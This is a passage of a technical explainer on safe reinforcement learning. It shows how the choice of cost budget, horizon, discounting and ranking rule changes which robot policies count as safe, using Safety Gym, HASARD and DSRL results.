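# How the chosen cost budget changes which robot policies count as safe

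## What is a cost budget, and how does it turn rollouts into a verdict?

A cost budget is the largest amount of recorded unsafe behaviour that a robot's controller may accumulate and still count as safe. The idea comes from safe reinforcement learning, a part of machine learning that aims to train controllers by trial and error without letting them do harm. Researchers call such a controller a policy. It is a rule, usually a neural network, that takes in what the robot senses and returns its next movement. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to increase its reward, a number it earns for progress on its task. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which rises whenever the robot does something the designers have marked as unsafe. The budget, usually written $d$, is the upper limit on this cost.

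### From rollouts to a verdict

Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, is the standard example. In its task PointGoal1, a small robot with one motor for turning and one for driving has to reach a series of goal positions on a floor scattered with hazards. The hazards are circles that the robot can drive through, and the shortest way to a goal may cross one. A complete run from reset to time-out is called a rollout, or episode, and lasts 1,000 steps in this task. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes the default setting, in which a step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise.

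Suppose the robot crosses one hazard for 12 steps and touches the edge of another for 6, giving an episode cost of 18. The layout changes at every reset, so the same policy's cost varies between rollouts. If five rollouts have costs of 18, 0, 41, 9 and 22, the average is 18. The policy is then safe under a budget of 25, although one rollout went well over it, and unsafe under a budget of 15.

Cost measures time here, so 25 steps inside one circle count the same as 25 one-step entries into different circles. Other designs count cost differently. Ray and colleagues add 1 per unsafe step, even if the robot violates two requirements at once. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) sums separate violation signals, so one step can add more than 1. In some tasks of the *CRAX* benchmark (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), the cost grows with how deep the robot has pushed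 into the hazard. All three papers use a budget of $d = 25$.

### The constrained problem in symbols

The mathematical form of this set-up is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book and which Ray and colleagues proposed as the field's standard. Over episodes of limited length it reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\right]\le d$$

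Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ is one rollout of it, and $t$ counts steps. The rollout ends after $T$ steps, which is never more than a fixed horizon $H$, and $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$. The expected value $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the rollouts the policy could produce, given random starts and any randomness in its actions or surroundings. So $J_R$ is the expected total reward and $J_C$ is the expected episode cost. The task is to find the policy with the highest $J_R$ among those whose $J_C$ stays within the budget. A designer who wants to separate kinds of harm can use several cost functions, each with its own limit $d_i$. Ray and colleagues describe these limits as hyperparameters, settings that a person picks.

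Computing the true $J_C$ would take infinitely many rollouts. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that experimenters instead compare $d$ with an average over finitely many. Tetteh and Fleming run each trained policy for 100 episodes, and Tomilin and colleagues use 128.

The definition applies to any policy, however it is built, and researchers now use it for vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which map camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the red block" directly to robot actions. In the usual construction, described in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a visual encoder turns the images into features, a large language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the movement commands. Most VLA policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, and this training objective contains no cost. According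 to *ShieldVLA* (2026), RT-2, OpenVLA and Octo were all trained without explicit safety considerations. Budgets are introduced in later training. *SafeDojo* (2026), for instance, combines a reward for completing the task with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and sets the limit $d$ on the discounted sum of those costs, which gives later steps less weight.

### A limit on the average or on the share of bad rollouts

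The CMDP constraint applies to the average cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still have some very bad rollouts. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but each of those 10 episodes has a cost of four times the budget.

A chance constraint limits the share of such episodes instead. In the form used by *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), the probability that the accumulated cost stays within $d$ must be at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the violation probability that the designer tolerates. The empirical counterpart is the pass rate at $d$, the share of rollouts whose episode cost is at most $d$. (Plotted against every possible $d$, the pass rate forms the cost distribution curve.)

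The two kinds of limit can disagree in both directions. Take the policy just described and compare it with an invented second one that costs 20 in 96 episodes and 300 in the remaining 4:

| Policy | Mean cost | Pass rate at 25 | Mean at most 25? | At most 5% of rollouts over 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 episodes at 0, 10 at 100 | 10 | 90% | yes | no |
| 96 episodes at 20, 4 at 300 | 31.2 | 96% | no | yes |

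Both verdicts are valid because they rest on different measures. The average reflects how far a bad rollout goes over budget, but clean rollouts can offset the excess. The share of rollouts over budget counts a cost of 26 the same as a cost of 300. Tetteh and Fleming favour a third measure, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which is 100 for the first policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses the strictest version of the share test, requiring the damage along a trajectory to stay under the budget with probability one.

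Most published verdicts on simulated robots are based on average cost, which Tomilin and colleagues call the most widely adopted formulation. Without further qualification, "safe at $d = 25$" therefore usually means safe on average.

### A training target and a line for judging

The budget is used twice, first during training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the benchmark, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a fixed fine, the designer has to guess the amount, and if trips pay well enough, reckless driving remains profitable. In constrained training, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, which is the budget, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues add that nobody can calculate the right fine for a desired level of safety before training,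 and that too high a fine may keep the agent from learning anything.

Lagrangian methods, the commonest way of doing this, work with the expression

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

in which the multiplier $\lambda$ plays the part of the fine. While the estimated cost exceeds $d$, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ and the policy gives up reward to reduce cost. Once the cost drops below $d$, the algorithm lowers $\lambda$ again, which frees the policy to go after reward. One would expect policies trained this way to end up near their budget, and Tomilin and colleagues did find that cost stayed close to the bound across most settings of two Lagrangian methods, PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID.

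The second job comes after training, when an evaluator runs the finished policy and compares its cost with $d$. Most studies use the same number for both jobs, but they don't have to. Tetteh and Fleming trained some Lagrangian policies with internal budgets below 25 and evaluated them against a budget of 25. The algorithm in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) changes its working budget during training and stops once the average cost settles within a small tolerance of the desired final budget. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, aim below the limit by adding two error margins to the estimated cost and requiring the total to stay within the limit. This keeps the true cost within the limit with high probability.

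An experimenter can vary the budget $d$ in two ways. One is to re-score the same trained policies at other budgets, which changes only the verdicts. The other is to retrain a policy for each budget, which may also change how the policies behave.

### Safety Gym's ranking rule

A pass or fail alone does not rank policies. The Safety Gym environments return costs but set no limit. Ray and colleagues leave that to the human designer. For their experiments they set $d = 25$ and proposed a two-stage comparison. Any agent over the limit ranks below every agent within it, whatever their rewards. Between two agents within the limit that have trained for equally many steps, one dominates if it is better on either reward or cost rate and at least as good on the other. The cost rate is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of training steps, so it measures how much unsafe behaviour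 occurred during training. If one agent has the higher reward and the other the lower cost rate, the rule does not rank them. Ray and colleagues present it as one of several possible rules, suited to some situations and not others.

The first stage of Safety Gym's rule can reject policies that earn far more reward than the one it passes. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests on PointGoal1, policies trained with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that enforces the cost limit at each update, had a mean cost of 19 and a total reward of only 2.9. Three other algorithms earned 25.4 to 25.7 but failed the first stage, with mean costs of 47 to 52. The rule therefore ranks CPO first, although its robot hardly does the task. CPO would not rank first if policies were compared on their worst 10% of episodes, where its mean cost was 139 and the other three had mean costs of 110 to 134. Each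 figure averages only three training runs.

To compare algorithms across many environments, Ray and colleagues convert the excess cost into a normalized violation:

$$\bar M_C=\frac{\max(0,\;J_C-d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\;J_C^{E}-d)},\qquad \varepsilon=10^{-6}$$

The reference value $J_C^{E}$ is the cost that PPO, a standard algorithm with no constraint, reached in environment $E$. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator positive if PPO meets the limit. If PPO's cost is 65 and a policy's is 35, the violation at $d = 25$ is 10/40, or 0.25. At $d = 10$ the same costs give 25/55, or 0.45, so the budget changes the size of a violation as well as the verdict. Any policy within the limit scores 0. Normalized cost is a different quantity, the measured cost divided by the budget, and it also distinguishes between policies within the limit. At a budget of 25, costs of 24 and 2 give normalized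 costs of 0.96 and 0.08, although both have a violation of 0.

Averaged over all 18 constrained environments, CPO reached 78% of PPO's reward with a violation of 0.593. TRPO-Lagrangian reached 33% with a violation of 0.018, and PPO-Lagrangian reached 24% with a violation of 0.026. Ray and colleagues accept violations within noise of zero and judged that the Lagrangian methods more or less reliably enforced the constraints. CPO therefore ranks below both, even though it earned more than twice their reward. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher reward and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate.

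Ray and colleagues argue that cost below the limit should not count in a policy's favour because safety requirements generally saturate. Once the system meets the requirement, which is the point the limit marks, reducing cost further no longer makes it usefully safer. This is a reasonable account of requirements with a known tolerance, but it supports a particular $d$ only if saturation happens there, and the argument alone cannot locate that point. It is also in slight tension with their case for the cost rate, where they prefer to count all costs, including those within the limit, because a lower rate means fewer unsafe events. The two positions are compatible if one concerns the finished policy and the other the harm done while training it. Still, a reader who agrees that fewer unsafe events are better may well want to know whether a finished policy's cost is 24 or 2.

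### Why the number needs a horizon and a discount

A budget of 25 unsafe steps is 2.5% of a 1,000-step episode and 12.5% of a 200-step one. Ray and colleagues divide 25 by 1,000 to get a target cost rate of 0.025. Tetteh and Fleming mention earlier work with 400-step episodes and a budget of 10, which is also 2.5%. Episodes that end early complicate the comparison. If a fall stops the rollout and each step costs at most 1, a robot that falls after 20 steps cannot exceed a budget of 25, however badly it moved.

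Discounting changes the scale again. Many algorithms multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If each step costs at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the sum cannot exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, even for a robot that is unsafe at every step forever. A budget of 100 would therefore pass every policy, and a budget of 25 would pass a robot that is unsafe about a quarter of the time.

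*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a conversion. If unsafe steps occur evenly at a rate $d_{\text{rate}}$ over $N$ steps, the matching discounted budget is $d_{\text{rate}}(1-\gamma^N)/(1-\gamma)$, or roughly $d_{\text{rate}}/(1-\gamma)$ for long episodes; its own tolerated rate of 0.1 becomes a budget of 10. *Safe CoR* (2024) writes the constraint as discounted cost at most $d/(1-\gamma)$, which makes $d$ itself a rate per step. One requirement, unsafe on at most 2.5% of steps, can therefore appear under four different numbers:

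| What $d$ limits | Value of $d$ |
|---|---|
| Plain sum over 1,000 steps | 25 |
| Plain sum over 200 steps | 5 |
| Discounted sum, $\gamma = 0.99$, long episode | 2.5 |
| Rate per step, as in *Safe CoR* | 0.025 |

The equivalence holds only when unsafe steps are spread evenly over the episode. In a 1,000-step episode, 25 unsafe steps have a discounted cost of about 22 if they come at the very start and about 0.001 if they come at the very end. Lim and Yoo therefore insist that the limit be on the same scale as the cost it bounds, and they note that many tasks state the limit as a plain episode total even where the theory uses discounted sums. A single study can use both conventions. Tetteh and Fleming train with discounted cost estimates but evaluate with plain totals, and Tomilin and colleagues define their CMDP with a discounted cost but judge each policy by comparing its average undiscounted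 cost with a budget of 25.

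## When can a change of budget reverse the order of two policies?

If an evaluator looks only at average cost $J_C$, a change of budget can affect whether the test separates two policies, but it cannot reverse their order. Suppose policy A has an average episode cost of 12 and policy B has one of 30. Below a budget of 12 both fail, from 12 up to 30 only A passes, and from 30 upwards both pass. B never passes at a budget where A fails. In general, if $J_C(A)\le J_C(B)$ and B passes at budget $d$, then $J_C(A)\le J_C(B)\le d$, so A passes as well.

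The same argument applies to any single number that an evaluator computes from the rollouts without using the budget and then compares with $d$, such as the mean of the worst 10% of episodes. Switching from one such number to another can reorder policies, as it did for CPO in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, but this reordering comes from the change of measure and doesn't require a change of budget.

Published comparisons usually also consider reward, rank policies by pass rate, or count the tasks on which each policy passes. With any of these, a change of budget can change the order. The examples below re-score fixed policies, so they show which finished policy an evaluator would prefer at another budget, but not what a training method would have produced if it had aimed at that budget.

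### When reward decides among the policies that pass

A common way to choose from a results table is to discard every policy over the budget and pick the one with the highest reward among the rest. Safety Gym's rule is similar but also considers the cost rate during training. If policy A has a lower cost and policy B has a higher reward, A is chosen when the budget is at least A's cost but below B's, and B is chosen once the budget reaches B's cost. With more than two policies, the choice at each budget depends on the reward-cost frontier. A policy is on this frontier if no other policy improves on its reward or cost without being worse on the other.

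Take a finite set of policies and list those on the frontier in order of cost, $c_1<c_2<\dots<c_k$, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$. Two frontier policies with the same cost must also have the same reward, since otherwise one would dominate the other, so such a pair can share one place in the list. The claim is that policy $i$ wins at every budget in the interval

$$c_i\le d<c_{i+1},$$

and that the last policy, $k$, wins at every budget from $c_k$ upwards. The proof has three steps.

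1. Rewards rise along the list. If $r_{i+1}\le r_i$, then policy $i$ would earn at least as much as policy $i+1$ at a lower cost, and policy $i+1$ would not be on the frontier.
2. At a budget in the interval, frontier policies $1$ to $i$ pass and the later ones fail. By step 1, policy $i$ has the highest reward of those that pass.
3. Now take a policy $x$ that is off the frontier and passes. Some frontier policy costs no more than $x$ and earns at least as much. (If the policy that dominates $x$ is itself off the frontier, move on to one that dominates it. The set is finite and dominance cannot run in a circle, so the search ends on the frontier.) That frontier policy passes too, so its reward is at most $r_i$, and so is the reward of $x$. The best $x$ can do is to tie with policy $i$ on reward, and in that case policy $i$ has the lower cost.

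No policy passes when the budget is below $c_1$. At every other budget the winner is on the frontier, and each frontier policy wins at some budget. So a person who picks the budget after seeing the results can make any frontier policy the winner, but not a dominated one.

The width of a policy's interval depends partly on which other policies are in the comparison. It is the difference between the policy's cost and the cost of the next policy on the frontier, so adding a frontier policy with a cost between the two narrows the interval, even though the original policy has not changed.

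### Four winners on one task

HASARD, a 2025 benchmark, is a good test case because its results table gives reward and cost for six methods on every task. Its agents see through a first-person camera in 3D worlds that run on the Doom video game engine. In the task Collateral Damage, the agent earns reward by hitting hostile units with rockets and incurs cost by harming neutral ones.

The benchmark's designers trained each method for 500 million steps with five random seeds. Standard PPO ignores cost. PPOCost subtracts cost from the reward at a fixed rate and has no budget. The other four are constrained methods: PPOLag is the Lagrangian method, PPOPID adjusts the multiplier with a feedback controller, PPOSauté adds safety information to what the policy observes, and P3O puts a penalty into the training objective. On the easiest of the three difficulty levels they finished as follows:

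| Method | Reward | Cost | Budgets at which it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOPID | 43.27 | 5.03 | 5.03 up to 5.97 |
| PPOLag | 29.09 | 5.61 | none |
| P3O | 46.52 | 5.97 | 5.97 up to 24.04 |
| PPOSauté | 26.08 | 7.09 | none |
| PPOCost | 68.71 | 24.04 | 24.04 up to 41.06 |
| PPO | 78.61 | 41.06 | 41.06 and above |

Four of the six methods rank first at some budget. PPOLag and PPOSauté never do, because PPOPID earns more reward than either of them at a lower cost. The default budget for this task is 5, and strictly, no method meets it. PPOPID exceeds it by 0.03, but the designers describe PPOPID as consistently meeting the constraints, so they evidently tolerate an excess of that size. Sampling error could easily account for it. At a budget of 6, P3O ranks first. At 25, PPOCost does, but it would lose that place if its cost were one unit higher.

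The table shows that the PPOCost policy is the best choice among the six finished policies for somebody who can accept a cost of 25 on this task, but it does not show that PPOCost is the best method for that budget. The constrained methods were trained towards a budget of 5, while PPOCost had no target and happened to end at a cost of 24.04. With a target of 25, PPOPID might have earned far more than 43.27.

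Other HASARD tasks are much less sensitive to the choice of budget. In Precipice Plunge, the agent climbs down a cave and incurs cost for fall damage. PPOCost has a reward of 237.72 and a cost of 0.69, while the next frontier policy, P3O, has a cost of 176.41. An evaluator could cut the default budget of 50 to 5 or triple it, and PPOCost would still rank first.

A reversal can also be too small to matter. In Detonator's Dilemma, where the agent blows up barrels and has to spare neutral units, PPO overtakes P3O at a budget of 14.28, but its reward is only slightly higher (29.67 against 29.62) and its cost is more than twice P3O's. A reversal on Collateral Damage matters more because switching from P3O to PPOCost raises reward by 22 points, or nearly half.

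### The policy that does nothing

A robot that never moves drives through no hazards and fires no rockets, so its cost is usually zero and it passes at every budget. If an evaluator adds this idle policy to the Collateral Damage table with a reward of zero, the policy ranks first at every budget below 5.03, where no policy passed before.

Training can unintentionally produce a policy that does almost nothing. In HASARD's Remedy Rush, the agent collects health vials and has to leave decoy items alone. On the second difficulty level, PPOCost ended with a reward of 0.01 and a cost of 0.03, about what an agent would get by standing still. The policies with the next-lowest costs were PPOSauté, with a reward of 3.72 at a cost of 4.80, and P3O, with a reward of 31.91 at a cost of 4.85. PPOCost therefore ranks first at a budget of 4.5, as the only policy within it, but at the default budget of 5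 it loses to P3O, which does a fair amount of the task. A constrained method retrained for a budget of 4.5 might well have done some of the task within it.

A stationary robot can still collect cost in some environments. Safety Gym's button-pressing tasks, for example, contain moving objects called gremlins, and Ray and colleagues note that the robot has to keep out of their path.

When the idle policy has zero cost, no other policy can rank above it on safety alone, whatever the budget. It has the lowest possible average cost, all its rollouts pass, and it passes every task. A ranking can therefore hold at every budget and still be useless for choosing a robot, so safety results need to be reported with the reward.

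### When pass rates cross

Some evaluators care more about how often a rollout exceeds the budget than about the average cost. Suppose policy A has a cost of 0 in 90% of rollouts and 200 in the other 10%, while policy B always has a cost of 15. At $d=10$, A passes in 90% of rollouts and B in none. At $d=25$, A still passes in 90%, but B passes in all of them. The order reverses at $d=15$, where B's rollouts begin to pass, and the pass rates become equal at $d=200$, where all of A's rollouts pass too.

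Policy B is safer by average cost, with 15 against A's 20, and the argument at the start of this section shows that no budget can put A ahead on that measure. The pass rate, which ignores how far a rollout goes over budget, puts A ahead at every budget below 15. Ignoring the size of the excess is reasonable if any excess ruins the outcome, as when the robot breaks a seal, but much less reasonable if cost measures how long the robot leans on somebody's arm.

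The reversal depends on ranking policies by the pass rate itself. If the evaluator instead requires a fixed pass rate, as a chance constraint does, changing $d$ cannot reverse the verdicts, because each policy passes once $d$ reaches the smallest budget that covers the required share of its rollouts. Raising the required rate from 90% to 95% does reverse their order. At 90%, A passes at every budget and B passes from 15. At 95%, B still passes from 15, but A passes only from 200. A study that reports a chance constraint has therefore made two choices that can affect its ranking, the budget and the required rate, and a range of budgets would test only the first.

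Pass rates can also change sharply near the budget. For example, a policy with a cost of 26 in 96 of 100 rollouts and 0 in the other 4 has an average cost of 24.96. It is therefore safe on average at a budget of 25, but its pass rate is 4%. At a budget of 26, its pass rate is 100%. Lagrangian training pushes average cost towards the budget, so a policy whose rollouts all cost about the same may well have a pass rate that changes sharply with a small change in budget.

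A theorem that holds "with high probability" may still allow such a policy. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy its algorithm selects during learning satisfies the cost limit. This probability is over the randomness of learning and model sampling, and the limit applies to expected cost, so the theorem sets no minimum for the share of individual rollouts whose cost stays within $d$.

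### The condition under which no budget reverses the pass rates

Write $F_A(d)$ for A's pass rate at $d$. No budget puts B ahead of A exactly when

$$F_A(d)\ge F_B(d)\quad\text{for every } d.$$

A's cumulative distribution curve for cost never falls below B's, a relation statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the usual definition, which calls the variable that tends to be larger "dominant". Because a larger cost is worse, it is clearer to say that A's cost is stochastically smaller than B's. Unlike dominance on the reward-cost frontier, this relation compares whole cost distributions and ignores reward.

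*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also states a classical result that explains why the condition is so demanding. One variable dominates another if and only if its expected value is at least as high under every non-decreasing function. For costs, this means A's expected penalty must be no higher than B's under every penalty that never falls as episode cost rises. If the penalty is 1 for any cost above $d$ and 0 otherwise, the expected penalty is one minus the pass rate at $d$. If the penalty equals the cost, the expected penalty is the average cost. So if A's pass rate is at least as high as B's at every budget, A's average cost is no higher than B's. The converse fails, as the example with costs of 0, 15 and 200 shows.

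The link between the curve and the average is easy to see as an area. For costs that cannot be negative,

$$J_C=\int_0^{\infty}\bigl(1-F(z)\bigr)\,dz,$$

which is the area between the curve and the line at 100%. In the example, A's curve is 0.9 above B's from 0 to 15, an area of 13.5. From 15 to 200 it is 0.1 below, an area of 18.5. The difference, 5, is the gap between the two average costs.

If two policies have the same average cost but different cost distributions, their pass-rate curves must cross, because the total area where one curve is higher must equal the total area where the other is higher. Constrained training methods that work as intended push the average costs of different policies towards the budget, and the closer they get, the less the average distinguishes the policies. If two such policies each have an average cost of about 25, an evaluator should expect one to have the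 higher pass rate at some budgets and the other to have it at others.

When the curves cross, the two policies have no overall order. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes this as a practical drawback of stochastic dominance, which is only a partial order and so cannot rank every pair. The paper still prefers dominance to a limit on expected cost where rare, severe outcomes matter, and calls for the trained model's cost to be stochastically smaller than a reference model's. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls dominance a strong requirement that is hard to enforce directly during learning. Both papers train with a measure of how much dominance is violated.

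Incomparability is less of a problem for someone who only wants to evaluate finished policies, because the budget at which the curves cross is informative. If they cross at 15 and every budget proposed for the task lies between 20 and 50, the disagreement below 15 has no practical effect. If they cross at 24, a ranking at a budget of 25 deserves little confidence, especially since curves from a small number of rollouts can cross by chance.

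### When the score is the number of tasks passed

A benchmark with many tasks often reports how many a policy passes. Suppose policy A has average costs of 10 and 60 on two tasks, and policy B has 30 and 35. At a budget of 25, A passes one task and B passes none. At 40, A still passes one and B passes both.

A is ahead on one task and B on the other, whatever the budget. The order reverses only when verdicts are added up across tasks, just as pass rates can cross when verdicts are added up across rollouts. Sorting each policy's task costs from lowest to highest shows whether this can happen. If A's lowest cost is no higher than B's lowest, its second-lowest no higher than B's second-lowest, and so on to the end, then no common budget lets B pass more tasks. Here A's lowest cost is below B's (10 against 30), but its second-lowest is above B's (60 against 35), so the order depends on the budget.

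HASARD's results contain reversals of this kind. Its default budget is 50 on three of the tasks and 5 on the other three. Multiplying all six budgets by the same factor and re-scoring the published average costs on the easiest level gives these counts out of six:

| Budgets | PPOCost | PPOPID | P3O | PPOLag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the default | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Default | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 10% above default | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
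| 25% above default | 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

PPOCost passes considerably more tasks than PPOPID at half the default budget, and considerably fewer at 10% above the default. P3O passes two more tasks than PPOLag at the default, but one fewer when the budget is raised by 10%. These reversals happen because PPOPID and PPOLag end within about 13% of their target cost on every task, so a small change in the budget changes whether they pass on many tasks at once. PPOCost has no target and ends far below the budget on three tasks and clearly above it on the other three, so the number of tasks it passes hardly changes.

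The top row is the most likely to mislead, because none of the policies in the table trained for half the default budget. Its zeros show only that policies aimed at limits of 50 and 5 do not meet limits of 25 and 2.5. When the benchmark's designers retrained PPOLag for the lower limits on this level, it stayed within them. The row at 10% above default is more informative, because it shows that PPOPID fails a strict count at the default budget by very small amounts, with costs of 50.53, 5.03 and 5.25 in its three failures.

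Averaging the size of the violations over tasks removes the all-or-nothing verdicts, but the budget can still reverse the order. Suppose A has costs of 10 and 60 on two tasks, policy C has a cost of 40 on both, and unconstrained PPO has a cost of 100 on both. At a budget of zero, the average normalized violation is 0.35 for A and 0.40 for C. At a budget of 25, it is about 0.23 for A and 0.20 for C. The order reverses because raising the budget to 25 reduces A's excess cost by only 10 on the first task and 25 on the second, but reduces C's by 25 on both. At a budget of 25, the average violation favors C, but the number of tasks passed favors A, which passes one while C passes none.

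### How far Safety Gym's verdict on CPO depends on its ranking rule

The best-known ranking in this field puts the Lagrangian methods above CPO on Safety Gym. It combines a reward rule with an average of violations. The ranking surprised Ray and colleagues because it contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO. The table below gives return first and violation second, each normalized so that unconstrained PPO scores 1. Point is a simple robot with two motors, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs.

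| Environments | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.240 / 0.026 | 0.331 / 0.018 | 0.784 / 0.593 |
| Point (6) | 0.348 / 0.054 | 0.565 / 0.014 | 1.005 / 0.353 |
| Car (6) | 0.373 / 0.004 | 0.374 / 0.022 | 0.794 / 0.361 |
| Doggo (6) | 0.000 / 0.021 | 0.054 / 0.019 | 0.552 / 1.065 |

CPO missed the budget that the Lagrangian methods roughly kept, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors in CPO. This part of the finding doesn't require a rule for ranking policies. In any environment where CPO's average cost is higher than that of the Lagrangian methods, no other budget would make CPO the safer policy.

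Exceeding the budget makes CPO count as worse because the ranking rule puts every agent over the limit last. Without that rule, an evaluator would have to weigh return against violations. Suppose the evaluator scored each algorithm by its return minus $w$ times its violation. Over all 18 environments, CPO would beat PPO-Lagrangian for any $w$ below about 0.96 and TRPO-Lagrangian for any $w$ below about 0.79. For $w$ between roughly 0.58 and 0.79, CPO would rank first among the five algorithms tested, including the two unconstrained ones.

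Ray and colleagues would reject such a score, because they argue that safety requirements and task performance need separate specifications and that a single number inappropriately mixes the two. Their argument is convincing when the cost represents harm such as injury to a person, one of their examples, because no amount of reward should justify that. It is weaker for the benchmark's actual costs, which count steps spent inside circles drawn on the floor or touching small blocks. Nobody has said how bad a 26th such step is, so it is hard to see why it should outweigh any advantage in total reward.

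A higher budget could also reverse the order without a change to the rule, because CPO could then meet the limit and be compared on return. The averages can't be used to calculate how much higher the budget would have to be, since the formula sets the violation to zero in each environment where a policy is within the limit. In a single hypothetical environment where PPO's cost is 65, CPO's violation of 0.593 at $d=25$ would correspond to a cost of $25+0.593\times 40$, or about 49. At that budget or higher, CPO would pass and its higher return would count in its favour.

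The results also differ greatly between robots, which the overall averages don't show. With the Point robot, CPO matched PPO's return with about a third of its violation, so a modest relaxation of the requirement would make CPO attractive. With Doggo, CPO had a lower return than PPO and a slightly larger violation, so no tolerance for violations would put CPO first on these averages. In practice, the Lagrangian methods hardly did better with Doggo. PPO-Lagrangian ranks above CPO under the ranking rule, but its return was 0.000, and it was no better at the task than the idle policy.

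These comparisons concern the particular policies those runs produced. Ray and colleagues used three random seeds per environment, tuned the settings by hand, and warn that the results do not show the best each kind of algorithm can do. They also left out the original CPO's learned failure predictor, which shaped the cost signal. Most importantly for the budget, they trained every constrained policy to a cost budget of 25. A designer who knows that CPO tends to overshoot could train it to a budget of 10 and judge it at 25, but re-scoring the published policies cannot show how much of its return it would keep.

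## What happened when studies used different limits on the same tasks?

Two studies of offline safe reinforcement learning tested five of the same methods on shared tasks and training data but judged the policies at different budgets, so their verdicts can be compared across limits. In offline learning, an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded rollouts and cannot try anything out in the environment. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, released DSRL, a set of such recordings for 38 tasks, and reported test results for seven methods. They made the recordings by training constrained policies while gradually raising or lowering the budget, so the data contain both cautious and reckless behaviour. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, used 26 of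 these tasks to compare a new method, FISOR, with six others.

Liu and colleagues test each method at three budgets, which are 20, 40 and 80 for the tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. They count a method as safe if its normalized cost, averaged over the three budgets, is at most 1. To imitate safety-critical applications, Zheng and colleagues use a single limit of 10 on the same tasks. Both studies run three random seeds with 20 evaluation episodes each, and both scale reward so that 0 is the lowest total reward in a task's recordings and 1 is the highest.

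### Five methods on CarPush1

The clearest disagreement is on CarPush1, where a small car has to push a box to a goal without entering hazards. Five methods appear in both studies:

- BC-All (called BC by Zheng and colleagues) imitates all the recorded rollouts and ignores cost.
- The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) predicts the next action from a desired reward and a permitted cost.
- BCQ-Lag adds a Lagrangian multiplier to BCQ, a standard offline algorithm.
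- COptiDICE reweights the recorded data to resemble what a policy within the limit would do.
- CPQ treats actions that are missing from the data as unsafe.

| Method | Reward, budgets 20/40/80 | Normalized cost, budgets 20/40/80 | Reward, limit 10 | Normalized cost, limit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.97 |
| CDT | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 2.12 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 1.33 |
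| COptiDICE | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 1.28 |
| CPQ | −0.03 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

In the first study, all five methods pass, with CDT ranking first on reward and CPQ last. In the second, only CPQ passes, and CDT has the highest cost of the five. The best safe method is therefore CDT in the first study and CPQ in the second.

CPQ's win means little because its reward of 0.08 is close to that of the least successful recorded rollout. CPQ also isn't a cautious method in general. On CarButton1, where the same car has to press buttons, its cost was about 40 times the limit in Zheng and colleagues' test.

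The two halves of the table also differ in ways other than the limit. The policies come from separate training runs, and the first study's verdict is based on an average over three budgets, while the second's is based on one. Both differences can be estimated, at least roughly.

### What an average over three budgets measures

Take a policy that ignores the budget and has an average episode cost of $C$. Its average normalized cost at budgets of 20, 40 and 80 is

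$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{C}{20}+\frac{C}{40}+\frac{C}{80}\right)=\frac{7C}{240}\approx\frac{C}{34.3}.$$

The number 34.3 is the harmonic mean of the three budgets. It is lower than their ordinary average of 46.7 because dividing by a small budget produces a large ratio, which gives the strictest budget the most influence. (The formula in the DSRL paper also adds a small constant above and below the line, to avoid dividing by zero. It makes no practical difference here.)

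A policy of this kind passes DSRL's test if its cost is at most 34.3. For example, a policy with a cost of 30 has ratios of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 to the budgets of 20, 40 and 80. The ratios average 0.875, which is below the limit of 1, so the policy passes even though its cost exceeds the smallest budget by 50%.

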